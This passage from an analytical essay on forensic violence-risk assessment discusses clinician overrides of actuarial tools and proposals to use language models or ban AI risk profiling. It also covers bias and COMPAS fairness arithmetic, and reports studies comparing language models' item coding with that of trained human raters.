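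*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) also found that overrides did not improve prediction in US federal supervision, where officers may depart from the risk level given by the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent and colleagues, 2022), a study of the youth version of the LS/CMI, cites two earlier studies in which overrides lowered the tool's predictive value. Riley (2024), writing about pretrial risk assessment, cites work suggesting that judges' overrides may favour white defendants more often than Black and Latino ones.

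It is hard to improve on a formula by overriding it. Suppose a yes-or-no formula is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, and a psychologist overrides it in 100. She is right in those 100 cases only when the formula is wrong. If she chose them at random, she would be right in 30 and wrong in 70, a net loss of 40 correct forecasts. To break even, she must pick cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, although it is wrong in only 30 per cent of cases overall. Being a good judge of people is not enough for this unless she is also good at recognising the formula's mistakes.

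Premise 3 therefore has reasonable support in corrections, but an override may not be a forecast. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, analysed 15,744 offenders in Quebec and found that overrides of the LS/CMI were rare and clustered in a few combinations of circumstances. They attribute these overrides to a perceived mismatch between the predicted risk and the management the offender needed. An officer might believe a man's low score and still raise his risk level to get him closer supervision. If that supervision then prevents an offence, the override is counted as an error. Studies of override accuracy therefore probably make overrides look somewhat worse than they are, although this does not justify overrides based on irrelevant characteristics.

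### The broken leg

The standard objection to formulas comes from Meehl himself. In his example, an equation gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The researcher then learns that he broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. She should ignore the equation, because the injury will keep him at home and broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in the formula.

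A forensic file might contain something similar. For example, a man with a high Static-99R score may have had a stroke that left him unable to move without help. Each such fact is rare, but there are many different ones, so together they could affect a sizeable group of people. Grove and Meehl call this one of the most important areas of study for clinical psychologists.

They reply that people see broken legs too often. The original example works because anyone can see the cast and everyone agrees that a man in a hip cast stays at home. Psychological evidence rarely offers either kind of near certainty. Suppose a prisoner tells the parole board that he has found religion and is finished with violence. The board may doubt whether the conversion is genuine, and even a genuine conversion has no known, reliable effect on reoffending. Yet a moving interview can make it seem decisive.

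They also argue from arithmetic. When the clinician and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians usually departed from the formula for good reasons, they would be more accurate overall. They aren't, so on balance their departures must be mistaken. Strictly, this holds only for the 64 studies in which the formula was more accurate. In the 64 studies that were draws, the departures must have been right about as often as they were wrong.

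The same paper acknowledges a gap in this argument. Many disagreements arise because the clinician has weighted the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, not because of any special fact, and these errors could outweigh a smaller number of valid broken legs. If so, telling clinicians never to act on a broken leg would make their forecasts worse. The paper proposes teaching them that the formula is generally better and that they should set a high threshold for departing from it. In 1996 its authors knew of no study that had tested this.

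The override research only partly fills the gap, because it mostly groups overrides together regardless of the reason for them. The Quebec findings suggest that many overrides were not broken legs. Genuine broken legs should vary from case to case, but Frechette and Lussier found a few recurring combinations. If a combination recurs, developers can add it to the tool and test whether it predicts anything.

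This argument supports restricting overrides rather than banning them. A service could require the psychologist to name the decisive fact, cite the evidence for it and explain why the tool does not already take it into account. Under this rule, the psychologist could override the score because of the stroke, but not because of a general feeling that the score is too low. The service could then record how these cases turned out.

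### Language models and rare details

Until recently, only a person could weigh the rare details of a case. Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, argue that language models can now do this too. They list four weaknesses of actuarial methods, which rely on structured data, cannot use rare details, have limited accuracy where outcome data are scarce, and do not justify the individual result. A language model combines information by algorithm, as an actuarial tool does, but it also draws on general knowledge, as a clinician does, and can give reasons for each case.

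The hearing transcript for the man who stabbed his neighbour might mention that his sister, who used to make sure he took his medication, died last month. No actuarial tool has an item for this, and no developer could find enough similar patients to calculate its weight. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about bereavement, psychosis and missed medication, so it can raise its risk estimate without having been trained on outcome data for such patients. Laqueur and Copus report that GPT-5 outperformed an actuarial model on parole hearings, though GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions.

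The argument is attractive because it answers the broken-leg objection without giving the psychologist back her veto. But it relies partly on older research whose findings haven't been shown to hold for language models. Grove and Meehl warn that actuarial procedures are only one kind of mechanical procedure, and that a computer-printed interpretation is not automatically a statistical prediction. The formulas in their review also gave exactly reproducible results, whereas ChatGPT-4o did not always repeat its codes in the TRAP-18 study, so it may not satisfy even premise 1. A service could fix the model version and average many runs, but this would remove only random variation and leave any consistent error in place.

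The broken-leg reply also applies to software. A model that can adjust its risk estimate for a sister's death can also adjust it for a moving speech about religion. Testing is needed to find out whether it overreacts less than a parole board does.

A language model's general knowledge may add very little by itself. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) includes a test of predicting reoffending among defendants whom the courts had assigned to different judges. The model received only the usual structured facts about each defendant, without a narrative, and its predictions explained nothing beyond what those facts already explained. None of the facts predicted reoffending well in this sample, so the test was hard. The result still suggests that any advantage has to come from details in the narrative rather than from what the model has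 read about crime in general.

Where a service has good data on outcomes, a purpose-built model may be the better choice. In medicine, Brown, Yan and colleagues compared language models with purpose-built ones on electronic health records in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, and the models trained on local data did better. The argument for language models is therefore strongest where outcome data are scarce, as with lone attackers. But the forecasts are also hard to check in these cases, because users need outcome data to check a language model's calibration, even if it needs none for training.

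Stanford HAI's *Why Zero-Shot Clinical Predictions Are Risky* gives a similar warning about a different kind of model, which generates possible futures from a patient's health records. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a return to hospital, the model reports a 60 per cent risk, but the rate among real patients may be far from that.

### How far the argument reaches

Everything so far concerns forecasting a defined outcome, such as a new arrest within three years, but much of a forensic assessment does not involve such forecasts.

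A formula can forecast violence well without explaining it. The HCR-20's historical items predict violence fairly well, but a community nurse could do little with them because they are static. She needs the formulation to know that she should watch for drinking and missed medication. The studies of clinical and mechanical prediction did not test such explanations. A psychologist who forecasts worse than a formula may still explain a case well, but that does not justify changing the formula's forecast.

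Treatment planning is more contested. Clinicians often say they want to change behaviour rather than predict it. Grove and Meehl answer that choosing a treatment already means predicting that it will make a bad outcome less likely. That is correct, and their review included some studies of treatment recommendations and outcomes. But an ordinary risk tool predicts how likely harm is, while planning requires predicting how much a given measure would reduce that likelihood.

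The patient at highest risk and the patient who would benefit most from an intervention can be different people. Suppose supervised housing would lower one patient's risk from 40 to 36 per cent and another's from 20 to 8 per cent. A risk tool would rank the first patient higher, but giving the only available place to the second would reduce risk by 12 percentage points instead of 4. A formula could in principle make this choice too, but it would need evidence on the effects of treatment, which follow-up studies of reoffending don't normally provide.

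Even comparisons of accuracy depend partly on values. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* found that a conventional protocol's forecasts were less accurate than those of a classifier that used only the base rate. Machine learning applied to the same questionnaire did better, assuming that missing a dangerous case is worse than raising a false alarm.

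The legal question differs even more from the forecast. A tribunal may accept that a patient has a 20 per cent risk of violence within two years and discharge him anyway, because the law does not allow detention at that level or because a supervised flat would be enough to manage the risk. The tribunal has accepted the prediction and decided a separate question. This is not the kind of override that worried Meehl, and the studies of overrides are not evidence against it.

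Laqueur and Copus were themselves cautious in earlier work on parole in New York. According to UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions*, they trained a model with 91 variables on 4,168 people released between 2012 and 2015. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing the arrest rate, either overall or for violent felonies. They proposed using the model to find faults in the board's decisions, such as keeping low-risk prisoners in prison, rather than to decide who goes free.

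## The third view: keep AI out of the risk opinion

Some critics would keep software further from the decision than Laqueur and Copus proposed for parole. They think a risk opinion should come from a person even where a machine forecasts well. Moderate critics would let AI help with the work surrounding the opinion, while stricter ones would prohibit all AI risk scores, including those that a human reviews.

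### AI around the report

In *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, Hudon (2026), who works at a forensic psychiatry institute in Montreal, sums up the moderate form of this view as "AI around the report". Hudon would let a language model index documents, build a chronology, transcribe interviews, summarise records with links to the source, and polish the wording once the psychiatrist has formed an opinion. Hudon would not let it judge whether someone is credible or faking an illness, explain why they became violent, or reach a conclusion about risk.

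His main reason is that a forensic report is expert evidence. An ordinary clinical note mostly records what a doctor saw and did, but a forensic report has to show a court how the expert got from the facts to the opinion. If a lawyer asks the psychologist why she gave more weight to the missed medication than to six quiet years on the ward, she can explain her reasoning and concede part of the point if the lawyer is right. If the weighting came from a language model, she can only repeat the reasons it gave, which may be unreliable, as GPT-5's were in the parole study.

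Under Hudon's test, AI may do a task if someone can check the output against the documents. Item coding, which the first view would delegate, passes this test for some items but not others. A reviewer can check a man's age at release in a few seconds. To check a code for insight, she has to weigh what he told three nurses and a psychiatrist over two years, which is close to forming the opinion herself. By this test, software could code most of the Static-99R but not several clinical items in the HCR-20 V3.

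Some of the permitted tasks are also harder to check than they look. In one study that Hudon cites, GPT-4 Turbo wrote hospital discharge summaries with slightly fewer invented statements than physicians (0.23 per summary against 0.31) but about twice as many omissions (1.75 against 0.86). In a 2026 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reviewers found invented material in 2 of 100 summaries and omissions in 25. A reviewer can check a statement by following its link to the file, but she can find an omission only by reading the file itself, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Hudon calls omission arguably the most dangerous error in forensic work, so it is a little odd that he counts summarising among the safer tasks.

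Polishing raises a similar problem. An editor might shorten "he appears to accept that he was ill" to "he accepts that he was ill". The sentence reads better, but the tribunal would think the man has more insight than the psychologist meant to suggest. Hudon himself warns that help with wording can change how much certainty or blame a report conveys.

He also acknowledges that little research directly examines AI in forensic reports, and that he inferred some of his recommendations from other kinds of medical writing. His case therefore rests more on what a court needs from an expert than on proof that AI opinions are worse.

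### A call for a ban

Amnesty International's June press release, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), demands a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration, even when humans make the final decisions. The full report, *Automating Suspicion* (2026), defines risk profiling as any assessment of how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule.

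Most of its examples come from welfare and policing. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used 315 facts about each benefit claimant, including age, gender and language skills, to choose about 1,000 people a year for fraud investigations. The city's own evaluation found the system only slightly more accurate than random selection. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* adds that the UK Ministry of Justice has been developing a tool to predict potential murderers.

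The proposed ban would cover some clinical assessment, though that is not its main target. It applies to criminal justice authorities that use "data-driven or rule-based" systems to assess whether someone will reoffend. A parole board that relies on a Static-99R score appears to be covered, even though an assessor can calculate the score by hand. A discharge decision in a secure hospital probably is not, since health care is not one of the three areas. The proposal is much wider than the ban in the EU AI Act, which covers forecasts of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits.

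Amnesty International's main objection is that governments single out people because they resemble past offenders, without any concrete reason to suspect them. This objection applies poorly to forensic patients. The man who stabbed his neighbour is before the tribunal because of something he did. A welfare office can also stop profiling and check claims at random, as Amnesty suggests, but a tribunal cannot discharge patients at random. Without a risk tool, it would still have to judge the risk, and unstructured judgement is usually less accurate than a tool.

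The objections to group data and biased records carry over better to forensic tools, which depend on both. But these problems are older than AI. Gooding and Maker (2024), in *The Digital Turn in Mental Health and Disability Law*, conclude that AI raises substantially the same issues as traditional risk assessment, though its speed, scale and opacity make some of them worse. Lee, Buchman and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, find that writers disagree about whether AI brings any serious new problem. An objection that applies equally to a clinician using a paper checklist is a good reason for caution in all risk assessment, which makes it a weak reason for excluding AI in particular.

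### Why violence is harder to classify than an X-ray

Software can learn to read chest X-rays because each reading can be checked against whether the patient has the disease, and the reading does not change whether he has it. Hogan, Davidge and Corabian (2021), in *On the Ethics and Practicalities of Artificial Intelligence, Risk Assessment, and Race*, argue that predicting violence is different because people act on the forecast, and their actions change the outcome.

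They imagine a man called John. An algorithm flags him as an imminent danger, and police go to his home. He is agitated, perhaps because the police are there. The police find a gun and evidence that he has been reading about school shootings, so they detain him and no violence takes place. An algorithm that learns from outcomes would record a false alarm and give less weight to the signs that led the police to John. Recording a success would be no better, because nobody knows what he would have done. And if the police visit had provoked him into violence, the algorithm would have counted that as a correct prediction.

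The argument is strong against software that keeps adjusting itself to live results, but weaker against a tool with fixed weights, such as FoVOx. Even so, FoVOx's developers also had to learn from patients whom supervision may have kept from violence. Clinicians have the same difficulty. Hogan and colleagues recall the Baxstrom patients, whom American psychiatrists had kept in secure facilities as dangerous. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1966 led to their transfer, few of them committed further violence, which suggested that psychiatrists had overestimated the danger and that detention had hidden the error.

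Amnesty International claims more broadly that the data needed to predict individual crime "does not and will never exist". The best evidence for this claim is a 2020 project in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes, such as a child's school performance or a family's eviction, from fifteen years of detailed data. None of their models was accurate. This is a good reason to doubt that larger models will transform forensic prediction, but violence was not among the six outcomes, and established violence tools do rank people better than chance. According to a follow-up study, such predictions may be inaccurate whether humans or algorithms make them. A tribunal that distrusts a score for this reason should therefore be equally wary of the psychologist's forecast.

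### Consent and harm

Before an interview, a psychologist can tell a patient what she will look at and what may follow from it. Hogan and colleagues argue that she cannot do this honestly if she does not know which parts of his record the software uses, or why. This objection is strongest against a model with thousands of unnamed predictors. If a language model codes the HCR-20 V3, she can still tell him which 20 factors it will look for and that she will check the results. She also has to protect his file. Hudon considers public chatbots generally unsuitable for identifiable case material and prefers a system the institution runs itself or controls by contract.

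Consent in forensic work is rarely free, since a patient who wants to leave hospital has little choice about cooperating. Technology could make this worse. Gooding and Maker discuss proposals to monitor offenders with mental illness continuously through phones and sensors that record movement, voice and heart rate. Under one proposal, the offender could choose between monitoring and confinement, which is hard to call consent. Prosecutors might also want the data, even if a clinic collected it for treatment. A paper checklist avoids this problem because it does not collect data from patients at home.

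A wrong rating can do severe harm. Lee and colleagues list restraint, injections and involuntary hospitalisation among the measures that patients at high risk of violence may face. An overestimate may also make a person more dangerous, because excessive intervention can increase offending, according to Hogan and colleagues. Longer stays in an institution can have this effect, and so can placing low-risk people among high-risk offenders.

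These harms follow from the error, whoever makes it, so a more accurate tool would cause fewer of them. Gooding and Maker cite a simulation using New York data in which replacing cash bail with a machine-learning instrument meant that 42 per cent more arrested people could go free as low risk. They reply that this does nothing for people whom the tool rates as high risk, who may face longer detention or closer monitoring. Both points seem right. The simulation concerned bail in a country that imprisons unusually many people, so it is weak evidence about discharge from a Swedish or English hospital. But it shows that a ban could also harm people who would have gone home if somebody had used the tool.

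### Group statistics and one person's liberty

A risk tool can place a man in a group in which, say, 40 per cent reoffended, but this doesn't show the tribunal whether he will reoffend. The legal scholar Bernadette McSherry, whose work Gooding and Maker discuss, regards this use of group data as a basic weakness of risk assessment. Judges may hear that a man shares features with high-risk offenders and conclude that he is one himself. Amnesty International objects that such scores deny people the chance to defy the pattern.

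Clinicians also reason from groups. The psychologist believes that missed medication is dangerous because of other patients she has treated or read about, and she cannot observe this man's future either. But she can listen to him. He may tell her that he stopped the tablets because they made him too drowsy to work, and that he has since changed to an injection. She can check his account and revise her view.

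This supports a right to be heard, which a service can respect while still using a score. The man would need to see and dispute the facts behind the score, and someone with the power to depart from it would need to consider his answer. This is fairly easy with a published ten-item scale but close to impossible with a model nobody can explain. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin would ban inscrutable tools from criminal proceedings even if they proved more accurate, though he thinks well-regulated risk tools could help the United States reduce its prison population.

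Expert reasoning can also be opaque, idiosyncratic and difficult to reproduce, as *Large language model approach to uncover reasoning patterns in forensic psychiatric assessment* describes. Unlike an AI system, an expert can be questioned in the witness box, though her explanation may be partly a reconstruction after the event.

McSherry objects most fundamentally to preventive detention itself, which she thinks violates the right to liberty when it rests on what someone might do. If she is right, replacing the software with a psychologist would not solve the problem. She calls structured professional judgement only the "least worst" option.

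### What biased records do to a score

Most studies of reoffending count arrests or convictions because nobody can count the offences themselves. Hogan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which police were more likely to arrest minority suspects even after the researchers allowed for the seriousness of the offence, the evidence, the presence of witnesses and the suspect's record. Another meta-analysis found a small racial bias in jurors' verdicts. *Biased and Biasing* describes bias at every stage of the justice system, from the first officers at the scene to the parole board.

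An invented example shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose that 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit a violent offence. Police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in the first group and half of those in the second, so the records show 300 violent people in the first group and 200 in the second. A tool that learns from arrests will rate the first group as one and a half times as dangerous. A follow-up study will find the same difference because it also counts arrests, so the tool will seem perfectly calibrated.

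A language model that only codes the file uses the same records, although it was not trained on these outcomes. If a man has three old arrests because police often stopped people in his neighbourhood, the model may count them as evidence of earlier violence, and so may a psychologist. Ward notes can also be biased, for instance if a nurse describes one patient as "hostile" and another who behaved the same way as "upset".

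Hogan and colleagues recommend tools that use psychologically meaningful factors, such as attitudes that condone violence, over tools that use any factor that correlates with arrest. This should help, since a postcode may predict arrest only because of where police patrol. But it is a partial remedy, because somebody still has to judge a person's attitudes, often from other people's notes.

### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

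The best-known dispute about biased scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use and that a defendant challenged in *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what defendants did over the next two years. As Amnesty International reports, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher-risk. White defendants who did reoffend were labelled low-risk almost twice as often as Black reoffenders. Even after ProPublica allowed for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to receive a higher score.

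Northpointe, the developer, replied that COMPAS was equally accurate for both groups and that a high score meant much the same for a Black defendant as for a white one. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Predictions of reoffending were correct for 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants. The two sides mostly disagreed about what fairness requires. ProPublica looked at how many people who did not reoffend had been rated higher risk, while Northpointe looked at how many people rated higher risk went on to reoffend.

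In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that a tool generally cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Her result follows from a short formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates as high risk, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders it rates as high risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and p is the base rate.

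Suppose that a tool has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it rates as high risk reoffend, and it rates 60 per cent of reoffenders as high risk. Half of the people in group A reoffend, compared with 30 per cent in group B.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have a high rating | 300 | 180 |
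| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend but have a high rating | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

People in group A who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive a high rating as those in group B, although the tool does not use group membership and a high rating is equally reliable in both groups. A service could raise the threshold for group A until its false positive rate matched group B's 17 per cent. It would then miss more of the people in group A who reoffend, and a high rating would usually mean a higher risk in group A than in group B. The conflict would disappear only if the groups had equal base rates or the predictions were perfect.

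Amnesty is therefore right that no technical adjustment can settle what is fair. But the formula applies to any division of people into high and low risk, including one a psychologist makes without a computer. Hogan and colleagues point out that it also applies when gang members are compared with everyone else, and few people would object to the difference in error rates there. If courts banned scores, the unequal errors would probably remain and be harder to see, because services seldom calculate a psychologist's false positive rate by race.

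The calculation also assumes that the recorded base rates are accurate. If group A's higher rate reflects heavier policing, some members of group B whom the table counts as harmless have committed unrecorded offences. The error rates are then wrong, and choosing between the two standards of fairness will not correct them.

### Biased clinicians and biased models

Unlike some others who want to keep AI out of the risk opinion, Hudon does not treat opinions formed without it as neutral. He cites a 2025 scoping review, a survey that maps the research on a subject, which found 10 cognitive biases across 24 studies of forensic psychiatry. Gender bias, confirmation bias and allegiance bias, the tendency to favour the side that hired the expert, were among the most discussed. The number of biases is not a measure of how often they change an opinion. A psychologist who knows about confirmation bias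 can still ignore evidence in the file. The review's more useful, practical conclusion is that structured methods look more promising than self-awareness.

Bias can affect what experts notice as well as what they conclude. *Under‐Interpretation of Neuroimaging Data in Insanity Assessment* describes a case in which two consultants started from the same interview with a defendant, but one found no relevant symptoms and the other found paranoid and bizarre delusions.

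A language model has biases of its own. According to Hudon, AI moves bias from the clinician's mind to the training data, the design of the system and the way people use it. He cites a 2024 evaluation in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which changing the patient's race, ethnicity or gender in clinical cases affected GPT-4's answers. These were general clinical cases, and developers have released several generations of models since, so the finding shows a risk but not its size in current models or forensic work. A diagnosis can also act as a stereotype, as in Kunen's example of the woman with bipolar disorder.

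Another problem is that, according to Lee and colleagues, risk tools become less valid as samples become more ethnically mixed, and there is too little evidence that the common ones work equally well across cultures. A language model that coded such a tool exactly as designed would reproduce this weakness, and so would a careful psychologist.

One advantage of software is that a service can test it directly for racial bias. It could take 200 closed files, change only the patient's stated race and any details that reveal it, and have the model code both versions. Suppose the code for poor insight becomes more severe in 12 files when the patient's race is changed from white to Black, and less severe in 2. The service would also have to run the unchanged files twice, because some codes may vary between runs anyway. If they hardly vary, it has found a bias and can measure whether new instructions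 reduce it. A psychologist cannot be tested this way, because she would recognise the second file.

Such a test is more necessary for software, because a psychologist's prejudice affects only her own cases, while a model's bias could skew results in the same direction at every service that uses it. But the test cannot detect bias already in the records. Both versions of each file contain the same arrests and nurses' notes, so a model could pass by coding both identically and still repeat whatever bias the police and ward staff introduced.

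## Whether machines code case files as experts do

The result of a risk assessment depends on the item codes, whether a psychologist or a formula weighs the evidence. Researchers have compared language models with trained raters on several clinical instruments. Few of these studies used forensic cases, and the main TRAP-18 study used only one.

### One case, eighteen items

Acklin and colleagues gave two trained people and ChatGPT-4o the same short, anonymised account of a severely paranoid man who had personal grievances and believed some conspiracy theories but had no ideology. All three coded the eight proximal warning behaviours identically, marking fixation, leakage and a directly communicated threat as present and the other five as absent, so kappa was 1.0 for every pair of raters.

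Agreement on the ten distal characteristics was much lower. The researchers thought ChatGPT-4o misinterpreted the negative wording of one item, "failure to affiliate with extremist or other group", so they also tried it with "failure to affiliate" changed to "rejection by".

| Pair of raters | Distal items agreed, out of 10 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First human and second human | 8 | 0.58 |
| First human and ChatGPT-4o | 8 | 0.62 |
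| Second human and ChatGPT-4o | 6 | 0.23 |
| First human and ChatGPT-4o, reworded item | 7 | 0.48 |
| Second human and ChatGPT-4o, reworded item | 6 | 0.31 |

The first two pairs each agree on eight of the ten items, but their kappas differ because their chance agreement differs. Each human marked four items present and six absent, so the chance agreement between them is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. ChatGPT-4o marked six present and four absent, so its chance agreement with the first human is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

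Two humans: κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

First human and ChatGPT-4o: κ = (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.62

ChatGPT-4o therefore has the higher kappa only because it used "present" more often than the humans. With ten items, changing one code shifts kappa by about 0.2. Even if the items were independent, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the human pair would run from 0.07 to 1.

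The choice of reference rater matters more. The researchers treated the first human's codes as the gold standard, and ChatGPT-4o agreed with them about as closely as the second human did. Against the second human's codes, the same output would have had a kappa of 0.23.

The new title brought ChatGPT-4o into agreement with both humans on the item it was meant to fix. But in that run ChatGPT-4o also changed "history of criminal violence" to present and "dependence on the virtual community" to unknown, so its overall agreement with the first human fell. The paper's statement that clearer wording improved accuracy is true only of the reworded item. The other two changes may have been unrelated to the wording, since ChatGPT-4o's codes already varied between runs.

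*AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment*, the paper on the later prototype, describes this earlier work as showing "expert-level reliability". This is fair for the proximal codes in one run, but it fits the distal codes only because agreement among the experts was not very good either.

### Five more runs

Acklin and colleagues then gave ChatGPT-4o the same case, teaching guide and instructions five more times. Agreement among the five runs was 0.69 for the proximal items and 0.67 for the distal ones.

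Only the third and fifth runs matched the humans on all eight proximal items. The first run missed fixation. The second added "identification" (seeing oneself as a warrior or an agent of a cause), and the fourth added "last resort". If the researchers had happened to use one of these three runs for the main comparison, they would have reported a kappa of 0.71 or 0.75 instead of 1.0.

None of the three errors would have changed the basic recommendation. All five runs marked leakage and the direct threat as present, so the recommendation in each was active management. The "last resort" code could still have done harm by making the case look more urgent.

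A majority vote over ChatGPT-4o's five runs would have corrected all three proximal errors. It would not have changed the coding of two distal items, "failure to affiliate" and "changes in thinking and emotion", which all five runs marked present and both humans marked absent. The humans may have been wrong about these two items.

The researchers had tried to prevent variation by asking for a temperature of 0.0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. A language model gives every candidate word a score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

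p(word) = exp(z/T) / Σ exp(z/T)

T is the temperature, and the sum covers all the candidate words. Suppose "present" has a score of 1, "absent" has a score of 0, and there are no other candidates. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "present" 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it picks "present" 88 per cent of the time, and close to zero it almost always does.

Developers normally set this number in the software that runs the model. Acklin and colleagues requested it in the chat message, which ChatGPT-4o processed like any other text, so the real setting probably stayed at its default. They suspected that the model had not applied the setting accurately, but a chat message may not be able to change it at all.

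Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, controlled the temperature directly. They used Mixtral, an older open model, to rate 100 conversations from a German crisis text line for young people on a 16-item suicide risk scale. They ran each combination of three temperatures and three instruction styles 30 times, producing 4,320 item ratings per conversation.

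With the temperature set to zero and plain instructions, the model was perfectly consistent across repeated runs in identifying who was at high or very high risk. Its agreement with four human experts was best when the instructions included worked examples, but even then Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was only 0.78 for the very-high-risk group. Thomas and colleagues also found poor validity on critical clinical items and concluded that such models are suitable for initial screening but not for detailed assessment.

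A temperature of zero also hides uncertainty in the coding. In the example above, an item that would otherwise come out "absent" about one time in four would always come out "present". The psychologist would then learn almost nothing from repeating the run (step four of the five-step procedure), and would learn more by rewording the instructions and checking whether the code changed.

### How closely experts agree

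Agreement among trained people also varies a good deal. For the TRAP-18, Acklin and colleagues cite a 2015 study with an average kappa of 0.895 and a 2023 study with ICCs from 0.20 to 0.63.

The PCL-R has more evidence from real cases. In *How reliable are Psychopathy Checklist-Revised scores in Canadian criminal trials?*, Edens, Cox and colleagues (2015) searched a legal database and found 102 cases that reported at least two scores for the same person. The ICC for a single rater was 0.59 overall, 0.66 in sexual offence cases and 0.46 in the others.

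To see what this means for a defendant, take the variance of 60 from the first section's PCL-R example, which is a standard deviation of about 7.7 points. The typical error in one expert's score is

7.7 × √(1 − 0.59) ≈ 5 points

on a 40-point scale. Two experts would differ by 7 points or more in about a third of cases. The PCL-R manual gives a typical error of 2.90, and Edens and colleagues think the true figure for scores in court is much larger.

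Clinicians can agree far more closely. Dåderman and Hellström (2018), in *Interrater Reliability of Psychopathy Checklist–Revised*, studied patients undergoing forensic psychiatric evaluation and found an ICC of 0.89 for the total score. They emphasise that training, experience and file quality can all affect scoring.

University of Toronto's *Psychopathy test used in Canadian courts unreliable, prone to bias* describes philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen's review of 3,315 Canadian cases, in which PCL-R scores differed depending on whether the prosecution or the defence had retained the expert. Using a language model would remove any incentive for the coder to please a client, but some of the same bias could return because the side using the model selects the documents and writes the instructions.

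How well a service's own trained staff agree with each other on the same files is a fairer baseline for software than the courtroom figure of 0.59, which could make almost any software look good.

### Newer models on other instruments

ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the evidence on newer models comes from outside forensic work. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match in method. The researchers gave 11 openly available models 678 interview transcripts from 373 people, most of whom were at high risk of psychosis. The models rated the severity and frequency of 15 kinds of symptom from 0 to 6, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of trained interviewers.

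One of the best models, the open Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached an ICC of 0.74 for severity and 0.75 for frequency on hundreds of transcripts. Trained human raters using two older interviews for the same purpose reach 0.79 to 0.88, so the model came fairly close to human agreement.

The average hides large differences between symptoms. For severity, the same model's ICC was 0.86 for hearing things that others do not hear, but only 0.20 for erotomanic ideas, such as falsely believing that somebody is in love with you. The model also tended to rate mild experiences too high. Its scores correctly identified 93 per cent of the people who met the criteria for high risk, but correctly cleared only 58 per cent of those who did not.

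Two experts examined the 15 model ratings that differed most from the human ones. In eight of them, the model had treated an unusual but normal experience as a symptom. For instance, it might give a high score for suspiciousness to someone who had been bullied and was worried about being bullied again. In four others, the model had counted a different symptom, mentioned in the same part of the interview, towards the wrong item. The experts sided with the model in two cases, and in the last case the model had misunderstood a situation.

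The first kind of error would matter a great deal in forensic work. A patient in a secure hospital who says that staff are watching him is correct, and a prisoner may have good reason not to trust his cellmate.

Of the model's summaries that experts checked, 2.7 per cent also contained false statements that affected the score. These usually said that a symptom had distressed the person or disrupted daily life, language that came from the scoring guidance. When the researchers added example cases to the instructions, some models included symptoms from the examples as if the person had described them. A teaching guide like the one for the TRAP-18 could introduce false evidence in the same way, so a reviewer should check that each quotation comes from the file.

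The researchers in this study had already divided each transcript by symptom, and the model read only the relevant part. The study therefore did not test whether models can find evidence in a long record, and neither did the TRAP-18 study.

### Agreement between machines

Language models often agree with themselves and with each other more closely than people do, but this does not show that their ratings are accurate. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, ChatGPT-4o rated 48 possible replies to someone with suicidal thoughts. Its ratings on different occasions had a correlation of 0.98, and their correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.93. Yet it rated 40 of the 48 replies more favourably than the experts did. Correlation does not measure this kind of error, because it stays the same if a rater adds a point to every score.

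*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) also found high consistency when models judged how safely chatbots had handled conversations about suicide. Agreement was 0.92 to 0.98 across five runs of the same model and 0.78 among four different models. When GPT-4o, one of the four, disagreed with clinicians, it most often rated responses as having a high potential for harm when clinicians had rated them as best practice. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* also found more agreement among AI models than among clinicians, though that pilot mainly concerns overall risk ratings.

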